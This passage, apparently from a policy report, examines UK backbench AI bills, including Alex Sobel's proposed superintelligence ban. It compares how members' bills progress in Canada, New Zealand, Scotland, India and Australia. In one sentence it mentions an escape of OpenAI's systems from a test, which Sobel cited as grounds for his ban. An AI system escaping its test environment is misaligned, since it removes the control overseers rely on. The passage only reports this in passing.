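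Visible victims helped, but Kidron had them too, including some of the most famous people in the country, and they could not overcome the government's fear of driving AI companies away. Low cost does not fully explain the results either, since Sobel's clause would have cost the taxpayer little until ministers decided to use it.

The government's initial position seems to have mattered more than any of these. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to regulate the companies developing the most powerful AI models and, in the same sentence, to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Ministers still wanted the deepfake ban, so Owen only had to persuade them to act sooner and write a stronger offence. An amendment to regulate AI companies would have had to revive a policy that ministers had quietly dropped.

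There are only three cases, and Owen's had every advantage at once, so they cannot show how much each advantage contributed. They do suggest which safety measures an MP or peer could most realistically attach to a government bill. One amendment that MPs debated on 16 June would have required the national cyber incident team to send the AI Security Institute technical information about incidents involving machine learning within 72 hours. It would have relied on reports that organisations already had to make and an institute that the government already funded. The amendment would not have stopped an AI emergency, but ministers would have found it hard to justify withholding this information from the institute.

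## What do backbench bills achieve when they do not pass?

An amendment at least obliges a minister to respond, as Alex Sobel had found with his clause on data centres. In September 2026 he nevertheless introduced a bill by the route least likely to produce an Act, and he can hardly have expected it to become law that session. Many backbenchers introduce bills without expecting them to pass soon, and political scientists have studied why.

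### Bills to pass and bills to make a point

The political scientist Mihkel Solvak concluded in a 2013 article that many private members' bills are largely expressive, meaning that their sponsors use them to take a position in public. Solvak called these bills "pseudo-legislation".

As in Britain, members of the Finnish and Estonian parliaments sponsor large numbers of private member's bills even though the bills are very unlikely to pass. *Sponsoring Private Member's Bills in Finland and Estonia* (Solvak and Pajala, 2016) also describes the Finnish and Estonian bills as technically simple and unimportant.

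A sponsor can have both purposes at once, so a bill is often hard to classify. The sponsor's later actions are a better guide than the text. Rosie Cooper accepted a much narrower sign language bill to get the government's support, and Baroness Owen moved her deepfake offences into a government bill as soon as she saw a faster way to make them law. Sobel's draft reads as if it might one day be enforced, but he has not publicly offered ministers a smaller version. For now it belongs mostly with the expressive bills, although its drafters clearly want it to become law.

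### Do MPs introduce bills to win votes?

A bill lets MPs show constituents that they work hard and care about a particular subject, even if the House never debates the bill. If voters reward this, an MP in a marginal seat has a reason to introduce bills that will fail.

In a 2010 article on Westminster, Shaun Bowler found that MPs with small majorities introduced more bills in the two parliaments from 1997 to 2005, and that MPs who introduced more bills did slightly better at the next election. But an energetic MP might introduce bills and also win votes for other reasons. In *Partisanship and Personal Vote-Seeking in Parliamentary Behaviour*, Fleming (2020) also doubts that Bowler left out ministers, shadow ministers and whips, who by convention do not introduce these bills, whatever the size of their majorities. Bowler's analysis covered 629 MPs in one parliament and 564 in the other,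 out of 659 seats, which seems too many if it excluded these groups.

Fleming's own study, a doctoral thesis, is much larger, covering 5,198 bills over 14 parliaments from 1964 to 2017. It compares Labour and Conservative backbenchers. Fleming expected MPs to introduce more bills when fewer voters felt very strongly attached to a party, because strongly attached voters seldom care what an individual MP does.

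Fleming's results are in the expected direction, but the effects are small. For an MP in one of the most marginal seats, a fall of ten percentage points in the share of voters strongly attached to a party is associated with about 0.2 more bills per parliament, or one extra bill for every five such MPs. When few voters are strongly attached, an MP whose majority is 20 points larger introduces about 0.1 fewer bills. The full model explains less than 5% of the variation in how many bills MPs introduce. The pattern is clearest for ten minute rule bills, as expected, since only they guarantee a speech.

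Lotteries provide better evidence because the result doesn't depend on how hard an MP works. In New Zealand, members enter bills into a ballot and officials draw some at random. Williams and Indridason's *Luck of the Draw?* (2017) found that survey respondents thought more highly of constituency MPs whose bills had been drawn, though this approval may not translate into votes. MPs in insecure seats were also more likely to enter a bill.

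Since 2004, Canada has drawn lots for the right to propose a bill or motion, and researchers have used the draw to measure whether proposing one wins an MP votes. Across six parliaments and more than 1,200 MPs, winning a place raised an MP's vote share at the next election by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.6, so the true effect could be zero. An early analysis of the first two parliaments suggested a gain of 2.7 points for governing-party MPs, but this disappeared when researchers added four more parliaments. Governing-party MPs got 63% of their proposals adopted, compared with 23% for the opposition, but gained no more votes from proposing them than opposition MPs did, which suggests that voters do not care much whether a proposal passes.

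Even if bills do not win votes, MPs may believe that they do. They may also be trying to impress their own parties. In *Private members' bills & parliamentary motions*, Oh and Indridason (2026) argue that parties in government and in opposition value different kinds of parliamentary activity, and that their MPs respond accordingly.

The hope of winning votes or promotion does not explain the British AI bills very well. Peers, who never face an election, sponsored five of the ten proposals since 2023. Sobel introduced a bill that his own party's government had rejected, which was unlikely to help him win promotion. These sponsors more likely care about the subject and hope to influence other people.

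### Debate, votes and publicity

Sponsors typically want to draw attention to an issue, gather support from other members and influence government legislation, according to *What is a Private Members' bill?*, an explainer for the Electoral Reform Society (Smart, 2022). Fleming adds that a bill can start a debate in Parliament. Sponsors also hope to put their colleagues' positions on record. The AI bills have done some of these things much better than others.

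Bills in the Lords have led to debates. Lord Holmes's bill was debated in March 2024, when Viscount Camrose had to explain why the government resisted an AI Authority, and Lord Clement-Jones's was debated that December. In the Commons, no minister replies to a ten minute rule speech. On 8 September the government told reporters what it thought of Sobel's ban before he proposed it, and nobody from the government had to defend that view in the chamber afterwards.

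Sponsors also usually fail to get a record of who supports them, because most ten minute rule bills are introduced without a vote. When MPs did vote on Leo Abse's bill to decriminalise sex between men, his large majority showed ministers that the House wanted the reform. MPs have never voted on the principle of Sobel's bill. The letter that parliamentarians sent to Andy Burnham three days after his speech gives a better idea of who supports the bill, though it names no opponents.

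The bill was most useful for publicity. Journalists had a date, a text and an MP to quote, and ControlAI had a specific proposal to ask other politicians to support. The letter would have been vaguer without a bill to endorse.

But publicity among people who already follow AI policy does not always reach anyone else. Asplen-Taylor's *Government to support the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* is a petition on Parliament's website in support of Lord Holmes's bill. In June 2026, three months before it was due to close, it had 36 signatures. It needed 10,000 for a written reply from the government and 100,000 for MPs to consider debating it. The petition about giving backbench bills more time passed 100,000, so people will sign petitions about private members' bills when they care about the subject.

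### What other procedures require of ministers

Backbenchers have several ways to raise AI safety that take less effort than introducing a bill. Most of them require the government to respond, which a ten minute rule bill does not.

| Procedure | What the member gets | Must ministers respond? | Recorded vote? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minute rule bill | A speech in the main chamber | No | Only if an MP opposes it | Sobel, September 2026 |
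| Private member's bill in the Lords | A full debate, if the whips agree a date | Yes, in the debate | Rare at second reading | Holmes, March 2024 |
| Westminster Hall debate | Up to 90 minutes on a chosen subject | Yes, in a closing speech | No | Mohamed, December 2025 |
| Short debate in Grand Committee | About an hour on a question | Yes, in a closing speech | No | Fairfax, January 2026 |
| Early day motion | A text for other MPs to sign | No | Almost never | Chatbots, February 2026 |
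| Petition | Signatures from the public | In writing, from 10,000 | No | Support for Holmes's bill |
| Written question | An answer on the record | Yes, in writing | No | Regulation "at the point of use", January 2026 |
| Select committee report | Evidence and agreed recommendations | Yes, in writing, by convention | Not in the House | Human rights, September 2026 |

On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety, which Parallel Parliament (2025) republishes from the official record. He used "AI safety" to mean the risk of AI directly harming or killing people, through weapons, cyber attacks, biological threats or a loss of human control. He had help from PauseAI, a campaign group, and asked for a cross-party AI bill and a select committee on AI. So many MPs wanted to speak that the chair, Dawn Butler, limited them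 to three minutes each.

Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, challenged Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, to bring the United States and China together to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be safe. In his eight-minute reply to the debate, Narayan mentioned Lake by name and talked about security standards and discussions at the G7, the OECD and the United Nations, but did not say whether the government favoured a prohibition. He said that ministers "do not speculate" about legislation, but that they would keep Parliament informed about any consultation. The debate ended with a resolution that the House "has considered AI safety", which committed nobody to any action.

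MPs learned something about Labour's promised AI bill, though mostly from each other. The Technology Secretary had recently given evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, reported that the Secretary had promised to legislate where there was a need but would not commit to an AI bill. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, said the Secretary had suggested there would be no general AI law in this parliament. The committee had been able to question her at length, and MPs learned more from her answers than from the speech that Narayan had to give.

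Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, held a short debate in the Lords on 8 January 2026, with ControlAI's help. The record in Parallel Parliament (2026) shows 13 peers, including the minister, speaking in 52 minutes. Fairfax made three requests:

- that the government publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat;
- that it prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in the UK;
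- that it promote an international agreement to prohibit it.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, accepted that some experts expected AI to match human abilities by 2030 and said the government was preparing for the possibility of rapid progress. He described funding of up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems under control. He did not directly answer any of the three requests.

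Much of his speech also resembled the one Narayan gave the month before. Both said that the country's future prosperity depended on science, technology and AI, that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Parliament can require a minister to reply, but the minister can repeat what the government has already said.

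Leong revealed more when peers interrupted him. Clement-Jones asked whether regulation at the point of use gave the developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong replied that AI had several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still trying to find out which to regulate. Baroness Kidron then pressed him on copyright and support for British companies. He said he personally thought it would be "very difficult for us to have one AI regulation Bill to cover everything", and promised to write to her. Ministers had been presenting their approach as settled, so his first answer was useful to anyone who wanted to change it. Sobel's speech in September gave no one a chance to ask such questions.

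An early day motion requires the least from MPs, who sign a short text that the House could in theory debate but almost never does. *Artificial Intelligence chatbots* (UK Parliament, 2026) calls for limits on chatbots according to the risk of mental harm, and for children to have access only where that is safe. It has 39 signatures, including those of its six sponsors. Of the other 33 MPs who signed, 22 were Liberal Democrats and one was Labour. The list provides some record of MPs' positions, but a missing name could mean opposition, indifference or a habit of not signing these motions.

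Written questions achieve more than backbench bills for the effort. An MP writes a sentence, and a minister has to reply on the record, even if the reply is evasive. The answers of June 2025 and January 2026 are among the clearest evidence that ministers were retreating from their manifesto promise.

A select committee report takes far more work than anything else in the table, and probably influences officials more. Sobel chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, which held an inquiry into AI and published its report six days after he introduced his bill. The committee found that regulators had no power to test AI systems before release or to block those that posed an unacceptable risk, and that the law placed most responsibility on the users of AI instead of its designers.

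The committee wants high-risk systems to need approval in advance, low-risk systems to face lighter duties, and every company in the supply chain to have obligations. It also wants a single independent body that can impose sanctions. By convention, the government responds in writing to the recommendations in such a report, normally within two months. A minister who rejects one is expected to give a reason.

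Sobel therefore had two very different proposals before the government in the same week. The committee suggested outright bans on subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling and biometric data, but not on superintelligence. Its report is better evidence of support in Parliament for regulating AI than his bill, because it contains what a cross-party group was willing to recommend after hearing evidence, while the bill sets out what he and ControlAI want. The report is not evidence of support for his proposed ban on superintelligence.

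The bill does have one advantage over all the other procedures, because its drafters had to decide what superintelligence is, who commits a crime and what the penalty should be. In the January debate, Camrose complained that governments, companies and researchers still had no shared definition of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people), but peers could discuss the danger for an hour without one. Once ControlAI had published its draft, critics could work out that it might criminalise an automated security test. Finding such problems before a government adopts the idea helps the campaign, even if it is embarrassing.

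### How would we know that a bill had changed policy?

Sponsors often claim success when the government acts on a subject after they have introduced a bill on it, but this timing is weak evidence that the bill influenced the government. A new danger may prompt both the bill and the policy, so that each would have happened without the other. MPs may also choose subjects on which they expect ministers to act soon, either to speed up that action or to share the credit.

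There are also a great many bills. MPs introduced 806 under the ten minute rule between 2010 and 2024. Suppose that governments would have changed the law on one in ten of those subjects within a few years anyway. About 80 sponsors could then point to a change that followed their bill, even if no bill had had any effect. (The one in ten is invented, but the problem exists at any plausible rate.)

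Better evidence would include:

- a record of what ministers intended before the bill, so that a change is visible;
- something in the new policy that is distinctive to the bill, such as an unusual definition or power;
- an account from officials or ministers who gain nothing by giving a backbencher the credit;
- a reason to think that other pressures would not have produced the same result.

Owen's deepfake bill does well on most of these. She can take credit for getting a ban sooner and making it stronger, but not for the government wanting one. The amendment did more than the bill to speed up and strengthen the ban.

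The evidence that Sobel's bill influenced the government is almost entirely its timing. In the weeks after his speech, ministers took the loss of control over AI much more seriously and tabled their own amendment on AI security incidents. But they were already considering narrower measures on the day he introduced the bill. The escape of OpenAI's systems from a test, which Sobel cited when he argued for a ban, may also have prompted both the bill and the change in policy. By December the Business Secretary had rejected the kind of law the bill proposed.

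Months of briefings, a bill and a letter probably affected how much attention ministers gave the subject, but there is no good evidence that the bill changed any particular decision.

The bill's effects are even harder to separate from those of the campaign around it. In the January debate Lord Goldsmith asked whether data centres should need emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Two months later Sobel was working on an amendment about such mechanisms. He might have got the idea from Goldsmith's speech, but ControlAI had helped Fairfax prepare for the debate and also worked with Sobel on the amendment, so the idea could easily have come from the group. Goldsmith and Arlene Foster both spoke in January and signed the September letter. They supported the cause before the bill existed, so their signatures are weak evidence that the bill persuaded anyone.

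The report from Lord Vallance's taskforce could provide a better test of whether Sobel's bill influenced policy. A recommendation for better incident reporting would be weak evidence, because others had already proposed that. A recommendation to ban automated AI research without human approval at each stage would be stronger evidence. The strongest would be a government bill that adopted the draft's definition of superintelligence, since few people outside ControlAI have proposed defining it that way.

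### Do these bills waste time or mislead people?

In 2014 the House's Procedure Committee criticised MPs who used expressive bills as "merely an advertising opportunity", and in 2016 it described the whole private members' bill process as largely "an exercise in futility". The Institute for Government considers it "essentially a fiction" that backbenchers have a reasonable prospect of passing their own legislation without the government's support, and blames MPs and parliamentary staff for perpetuating that fiction.

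The complaint that these bills waste time is the weaker one. The ten minute rule takes up at most 20 minutes on two days a week, plus the time for an occasional vote, and a presentation bill takes almost none. Clerks and whips have to keep track of hundreds of titles, but the bills at the bottom of a Friday list do not delay the ones at the top. The larger burden falls on campaigners. ControlAI put money and expert help into a long draft that no committee is likely to examine, and could have put some of both into an amendment on incident reporting or a statutory basis for the AI Security Institute.

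The risk of misleading supporters is more serious. A headline about a bill to ban superintelligence suggests that Parliament is deciding whether to ban it. The official website lists the bill and a date for its second reading, but only visitors who know how Friday sittings work would realise that a bill in 12th place will not be debated. Someone who writes to their MP, sees the bill introduced and then hears nothing more may reasonably conclude that Parliament ignored them. Sponsors could avoid this by saying from the start that the bill will almost certainly fail and explaining what they want from it. Dawn Butler came close to doing so when she asked the government to adopt her proposals on AI likenesses.

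Defenders of these bills reply that many reforms failed several times before they passed. The Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's Parliament, makes this argument in its 2023 handbook. India last passed a private member's bill in 1970, but the handbook claims that such bills "often act as precursors or catalysts for future official enactments". A bill can be a precursor without having any effect on later legislation, and the Rajya Sabha has an obvious interest in believing that its members' bills are catalysts.

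The abolition of the death penalty in Britain is a more convincing example. The Labour backbencher Sydney Silverman got an abolition bill through the Commons in 1956, but the Lords rejected it. The next year the Conservative government, which did not want abolition, restricted hanging to certain kinds of murder. The failed bill very probably contributed to this compromise, because ministers now knew that most MPs wanted abolition. In 1965 Parliament passed another of Silverman's bills, which ended hanging for murder, at first for a five-year trial period.

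People remember Silverman because he eventually won. Measuring how much repetition helps would require counting how many of all failed bills later led to a law, and no such count seems to exist for Westminster. Repetition does not always work. Committees and researchers have been proposing changes to the private members' bill procedure since 2009, with almost no effect. Holmes introduced his AI bill twice, and the second version got less far than the first. Camrose did come to support ControlAI's campaign, but only after he had left the government.

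Unlike the AI bills, Silverman's first bill had also won a vote after MPs debated it, so ministers who ignored it knew how many MPs they were defying. This difference matters more than persistence. Sobel can reintroduce his ban every session, but until the House votes, ministers can ignore it without finding out whether they would lose a vote on it.

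## How do AI bills from individual members fare in other parliaments?

In some other parliaments, ministers would find it harder to avoid a vote on a bill like Alex Sobel's. Canada and New Zealand use a lottery to decide which backbench bills go forward, then give each one a time-limited debate that ends in a vote. The Scottish Parliament treats a member's bill much like a government bill once a committee has approved it. India and Australia set aside time for members' bills but do not guarantee a vote.

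Individual members in these countries have introduced several AI bills, mostly about deepfakes. None appears to have become law by December 2026. A New Zealand bill probably came closest. Parliament backed it unanimously at its first vote, but an election then reduced the time available to consider it.

### Getting a slot, a debate and a vote

| Parliament | How a member gets a slot | Time set aside | Guaranteed vote? | Bills that became law |
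|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (Commons) | Lottery of backbench MPs | One hour each sitting day | Yes, after at most two hours at second reading | 69 of 3,224, counting from 1994 (2.1%) |
| New Zealand | Ballot of draft bills, or support from 61 members outside the government | Every other Wednesday that the House sits | Yes, once a bill's turn comes | 15 in the parliament of 2020–23 |
| Australia (federal) | In the lower house, a committee of MPs chooses | Mainly Mondays in the lower house | No | 30 since 1901 |
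| India | Ballot | Two and a half hours on Fridays | No | 14, none since 1970 |
| Scotland | Support from 18 members, then a committee's approval | None of its own | Yes, as for a government bill | 31 of 74 since 1999 (42%) |

Canada offers the clearest contrast with Westminster. At the start of each parliament, a lottery sets the order in which backbench MPs take their turns. Feldman and Nag (2025), in *Senate Public Bills in Canada*, explain that an MP may introduce any number of bills but can advance only one when their turn comes. The House debates that bill for at most two hours at second reading and then votes, so opponents cannot block it by talking until time runs out. Later stages have time limits too.

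Canadian backbenchers also get more time. The sitting days listed in Sotiropoulos's *Private Members' Bills in Recent Minority and Majority Parliaments* average about 110 a year across the five parliaments from 1997 to 2011. At an hour a day, that is about 110 hours a year, compared with 65 in a session at Westminster. A Canadian MP's bill also keeps its progress in the Commons from one session to the next, unless there is an election in between.

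In return, Canadian MPs accept some screening of their bills. A subcommittee can stop a bill from going to a vote if it clearly violates the constitution, falls outside federal powers, repeats something the House has already decided, or covers the same matter as an item the government has put on notice. Ministers could therefore block a backbench AI bill by giving notice of one of their own, though many sponsors would welcome a government bill. A bill that needs public money also requires a "royal recommendation", which only ministers can provide.

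New Zealand's lottery selects bills instead of members. Only eight members' bills can be before the House at a time. When a space opens, officials draw a replacement from about 90 bills in an old biscuit tin, according to *Categories and strategy* (2025), a report by the country's public broadcaster, RNZ. A sponsor must have a complete draft to enter, whereas a British MP only needs to sign a book. Backbenchers from the governing parties enter some very narrow bills partly to reduce the chance that an opposition bill is drawn.

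In New Zealand, a member's bill can skip the draw if it has 61 supporters, not counting members of the government, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Members' Bills Ballots*. The opposition parties had 55 seats in the parliament elected in 2023, so even if they all agreed, they needed at least six backbenchers from the governing side. A sponsor with that much support has already shown that a majority is likely, but the government can still veto a bill that would cost a lot of money, even after the House has passed it.

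### Why Scotland's success rate looks so high

The Scottish Parliament screens members' proposals mostly before they become bills. According to Dixon and Griffiths in *Private Members’ Bills in Westminster and Beyond*, a member publishes a draft proposal, normally consults the public, and finds 18 members from different parties to support it. A committee then considers the full text, with an explanation of the policy and an estimate of its cost. Each member can introduce at most two bills between elections.

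Members get much more help than at Westminster. A unit of parliamentary staff advises on policy from the start, provides legal advice and can hire outside lawyers to draft the bill. After introduction, the bill goes through the same three stages as a government bill. The main risk is that the committee's report will not support the bill's general principles, since a bill rarely survives without that support.

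Scotland's 42% is about ten times Westminster's overall rate, but it excludes proposals that had too little support to become bills. A proposal with only 12 supporters, for example, does not count as a failure. Westminster's ballot bills are a closer comparison because they have also been through a selection stage, although they are selected by lot rather than by colleagues' support. They become law 38% of the time, only slightly less often than Scottish bills.

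The Scottish system would suit a carefully drafted AI bill with some cross-party support. It would have exposed the wrong cross-references in Sobel's draft before anyone introduced it. But the Scottish Parliament could not pass a bill like his, because only the UK Parliament can legislate on defence and national security, and the presiding officer must state whether each bill is within the Scottish Parliament's powers. A member there could more realistically propose a change to Scottish criminal law, for example on deepfakes.

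### Where most bills are never debated

Indian MPs have the least chance of success. Both houses discuss members' bills in the last two and a half hours of Friday sittings. PRS Legislative Research's *Fridays in Parliament are graveyard of ideas even under Modi govt* argues that few ideas raised in this slot go any further. No time limit forces a debate to end in a vote, and sponsors often withdraw their bills after a minister has replied.

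Dataful's *Historical Data of Parliament*, which draws on a government handbook, lists 14 private members' bills that became law in India between 1954 and 1970 and none afterwards. By PRS's count, seven, or half the total, became law under the first elected parliament, from 1952 to 1957.

In India, the bills mostly fail because nobody discusses them. PRS Legislative Research's *Private Members Bills in Lok Sabha 2010* found that the lower house discussed barely 4% of about 300 members' bills in the parliament of 2004 to 2009. The share has since fallen. Drishti IAS, a civil service exam coaching company, reports that from 2019 to 2024 the lower house discussed two of the 729 bills introduced there and the upper house discussed 14 of 705. That is about 1.1% across both houses, so an Indian AI bill is less likely to be debated than a British private member's bill is to become law.

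Bills from individual members fare little better in Australia. In the lower house, a member can present a bill on a Monday and speak for up to ten minutes, much like a British MP with a ten minute rule bill. A committee of MPs then decides whether the bill gets any more time. If it gets none over the next eight sitting Mondays, it drops off the list. Senators have their own time for bills, and governments often lack a majority in the Senate, so a senator's bill can pass there and then stop in the lower house.

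Thirty bills from outside the government have become law since 1901, according to the encyclopedia article *Private member's bill*. Senators introduced 13, members of the lower house introduced ten, and the presiding officers of the two houses introduced the other seven. The 23 from ordinary legislators average about one every five and a half years.

### The AI bills

Seven bills show what individual members in these countries have tried to do about AI. One is from the Australian state of New South Wales.

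| Bill | Sponsor | Aim | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation (New Zealand) | Laura McClure, ACT | Extend the law on intimate images to deepfakes | Unanimous first reading, May 2026; then in committee |
| Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material (Australia) | Kate Chaney, independent | Ban AI tools made to produce abuse images | Introduced July 2025 |
| My Face, My Rights (Australia) | David Pocock, independent senator | Let people act against deepfakes of themselves | Introduced November 2025 |
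| Deepfake Sexual Material (New South Wales) | Felicity Wilson, Liberal | Criminalise making sexual deepfakes | Introduced August 2025; lapsed February 2026 |
| Regulation of Deepfake (India) | Shrikant Shinde, Shiv Sena | Require consent from the person shown | Introduced December 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) (India) | Bharti Pardhi, BJP | Create an ethics committee and fines for misuse | Introduced December 2025 |
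| Protection of Minors in the Digital Age (Canada) | Michelle Rempel Garner, Conservative | Protect children online and cover intimate deepfakes | First version lapsed in 2025; reintroduced that June |

Six of the seven deal with fake or abusive images of people, probably for the same reasons that Baroness Owen's deepfake offences succeeded in Britain.

McClure's bill shows how little drafting this can take. The *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (New Zealand Legislation) would add images that someone has "created, synthesised, or altered" to the definition of an intimate visual recording in two existing Acts. The offences already in those Acts would then apply to deepfakes, so McClure did not have to define AI.

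She had shown Parliament a fake nude photograph of herself to argue for a change in the law. In July 2026 she told the committee considering the bill that police struggled to prosecute people over explicit deepfakes because they had to prove intent to cause harm. The Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026) reports that she also encouraged MPs to consider more education, a wider review of the law and possibly regulation of AI itself.

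McClure's party was part of the governing coalition, every party supported the bill at first reading, and it would have cost little, but too little of the parliamentary term remained. The committee stage began on 20 May, with a report due on 19 November, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026). Parliament was due to dissolve on 1 October, seven weeks earlier. News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026) reports that 25 bills were still in committee when MPs left, and McClure's was almost certainly one of them. The new Parliament can vote to revive unfinished bills, so the work may not be wasted.

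In Australia, possessing child abuse images was already a crime. Chaney's bill would also have made it an offence to download or supply software designed to produce such images, or to collect data for training that software. In September 2025, about five weeks after she introduced the bill, the government announced that it would restrict apps that create fake nude pictures. Chaney may have helped to bring this about, though ministers were already under pressure over the same apps.

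Pocock's bill, which is closer to Dawn Butler's in Britain, would let people complain to Australia's online safety regulator about deepfakes made without their consent, and sue those responsible. Pocock is an independent senator, so he needs other parties' votes to pass it in the Senate and the government's to pass it in the lower house.

Wilson's bill in New South Wales lapsed six months after introduction without reaching the state's upper house, according to NSW Parliament's *Crimes Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2025* (2025). This may not have disappointed her, because the state government had by then passed its own law against making sexual deepfakes. A count of successful bills would treat hers as a failure, although the conduct she wanted to ban is now a crime.

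The two Indian bills came as MPs introduced proposals on subjects from "digital harms to workplace rights" (Bagaria, 2025, *Why private member Bills matter*). Shinde's party supports the government, and Pardhi belongs to the main governing party. These ties may help them persuade ministers to act, but don't give them a better claim to a Friday debate. Pardhi's bill is the only one of the seven that tries to regulate AI in general, and it is the least likely to become law in that form.

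In Canada, Rempel Garner included intimate deepfakes in a much broader bill on children's safety online. The 2025 election ended her first attempt. That December, the government put an offence covering sexual deepfakes into a criminal justice bill of its own. The government had found a general AI law much harder to pass. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill, had died when the session ended in January 2025.

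None of these seven bills is about catastrophic risk, and no member of the national parliaments of Canada, Australia, New Zealand or India seems to have introduced one that is, so Sobel's ban has no obvious counterpart there. In June 2026, Canadian lawmakers did call for a treaty against superintelligence. A public call doesn't require a lottery place or a drafted bill, but it also lets supporters avoid deciding what a ban should cover. There is a reasonable case for starting with a treaty, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most advanced models and a Canadian law could do little to stop them.

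### Does a guaranteed vote or a minority government help?

Canada is a useful test, since its backbenchers have a guaranteed vote and its governments often lack a majority. J-Source's *The Unknowable Country*, a column on a Canadian journalism website, counts 3,224 members' bills in the Commons from January 1994, of which 69 became law. The success rate of 2.1% is about half of Westminster's. (The count includes reinstated bills, which probably makes the rate look slightly worse than it was.)

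The guarantee helps only the bill that an MP chooses when their turn comes, but Canadian MPs introduce many more. Sotiropoulos estimates that over 90% never get past introduction, and notes that two MPs from the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP) introduced 108 bills between them in the two parliaments from 2006 to 2011. The few bills that reach a debate can therefore have decent odds even though the overall success rate is low.

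It might seem that a minority government would make a large difference, because the opposition parties can outvote it. The figures that Sotiropoulos gives for five parliaments allow a rough comparison:

| | Majority governments, 1997–2004 | Minority governments, 2004–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' bills | 609 | 1,059 |
| Sitting days | 795 | 741 |
| Became law | 9 | 14 |
| Success rate | 1.5% | 1.3% |
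| New laws per 100 sitting days | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The success rate fell slightly under minority governments, but only because MPs introduced many more bills. New laws per sitting day rose by about two thirds, although with only 23 laws in total, some of the increase could be chance. In 2003, shortly before the first of these minority governments, the House also made nearly all bills on its priority list votable, so the table can't separate the effect of a guaranteed vote from that of a minority government.

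Opposition MPs still had little success. Only one of the 595 bills the NDP introduced across the five parliaments became law. Sotiropoulos blames the growing number of bills, strict party discipline and obstruction in the Senate, Canada's appointed upper house. Former MPs said in interviews that there were "no real free votes", even on members' bills.

Backbench bills seem to have done much better after the Conservatives won a majority in 2011. Sixty-three members' bills became law while Stephen Harper was prime minister, from 2006 to 2015. At most 14 came from the minority parliaments, which leaves about 50 for the four years from 2011, though the counts may not match exactly. Many changed the criminal law. A guaranteed vote is most useful to an MP whose own party has a majority and likes the bill, while an opposition MP's bill may just be defeated sooner.

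### A worked case: two Canadian climate bills

Two climate change bills show what can happen when a backbencher defeats a minority government. They are a better guide to an AI safety bill than most other bills because both tried to make an unwilling government address a long-term danger.

After Harper's Conservatives took office in 2006, the Liberal MP Pablo Rodriguez introduced a bill to make the government plan how it would meet Canada's targets under the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate agreement. Ministers opposed it, but the opposition parties had enough votes to pass it in the Commons, and Liberals still had a majority in the Senate. It became law in June 2007.

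The government published the plans the Act required but did not intend to meet the Kyoto targets. An environmental group went to court, and in 2008 a judge ruled that it was up to Parliament, not the courts, to hold ministers to the targets. The Conservatives won a majority in 2011 and repealed the Act the following year.

An earlier NDP bill, C-311, would have set new emissions targets. MPs passed it in May 2010 by 149 votes to 136, again against the government's wishes. By then Harper had appointed enough senators to make the Conservatives the largest party in the Senate, and the bill failed there.

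A British AI bill could have similar problems even if the government lost its majority. Peers could delay it until it ran out of time, and if it became law, a government that opposed it could carry out its duties under the law slowly or badly. The main criminal offence in Sobel's draft depends less on ministers because prosecutors could bring a case, but they would still need evidence from inside AI companies.

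The Brexit Acts of 2019 worked better because they gave the prime minister one specific task with a deadline a few weeks away. Backbenchers who want to force a government to act on AI would do well to choose an equally specific task, such as publishing a test result by a certain date.

### Senators and coalitions

In Canada, the Senate can be the better place to introduce a bill. Any senator may do so without entering a lottery. If the bill passes the Senate, an MP can sponsor it in the Commons without waiting for their turn or giving up their place on the list. Feldman and Nag note that some sponsors have the same bill introduced in both houses, hoping that the Senate version will arrive first. At Westminster, by contrast, a bill from the Lords has to wait behind those already in the Commons queue.

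Canadian senators introduced a record 92 bills in the session from 2021 to 2025, and 43 different senators sponsored them. In that parliament, and in the one from 2015 to 2019, more senators' bills became law than government bills that started in the Senate. A Canadian campaign for an AI law should probably look for a senator to sponsor its bill before it approaches an MP. The main risks are that Senate debates have no overall time limit and that a senator's bill loses all its progress when a session ends.

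In New Zealand, coalitions have given opposition members more chances to pass bills than their share of seats would suggest. RNZ reports that 15 members' bills became law in the 2020–23 parliament, when Labour had a majority of its own, and that ten came from Labour or its Green partners. In the next parliament, with three parties in government, six opposition bills and four from the governing side had passed by August 2025.

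Those opposition members passed their bills by dividing the coalition. New Zealand First, a governing party, supported Labour MP Camilla Belich's bill to make it a crime for employers to steal wages, while its two coalition partners voted against it. National, the largest governing party, supported another of her bills, on employees' right to discuss their pay, but the other two did not. An AI bill could succeed in the same way if one party in a coalition worried more about AI than its partners did. A single-party government like Britain's has no coalition partner to win over, so a sponsor has to persuade individual government MPs to rebel.

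Even broad support may not be enough to pass a member's bill. Belich and Greg Fleming, a National MP, sponsored a bill that would make large companies report on slavery in their supply chains. It was the first bill to skip the ballot with the support of 61 members, and Fleming thanked the prime minister for his help. News Wire's *Modern slavery bill passes select committee with nine sitting days left* (2026) reports that the committee received written submissions from 347 groups and individuals and recommended the bill by a majority, with only ACT opposed to it as a whole.

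The committee reported on 31 August, when nine sitting days remained before the election. The bill still needed a second reading, a detailed stage in the full House and a third reading. Only one or two of those days would normally have gone to members' bills, and the bill did not complete its stages in time. Ministers could have given it some of the days set aside for government business. Opponents in New Zealand cannot easily block a bill by prolonging debate until time runs out, but a government can still let one fail by using the remaining days for other business.

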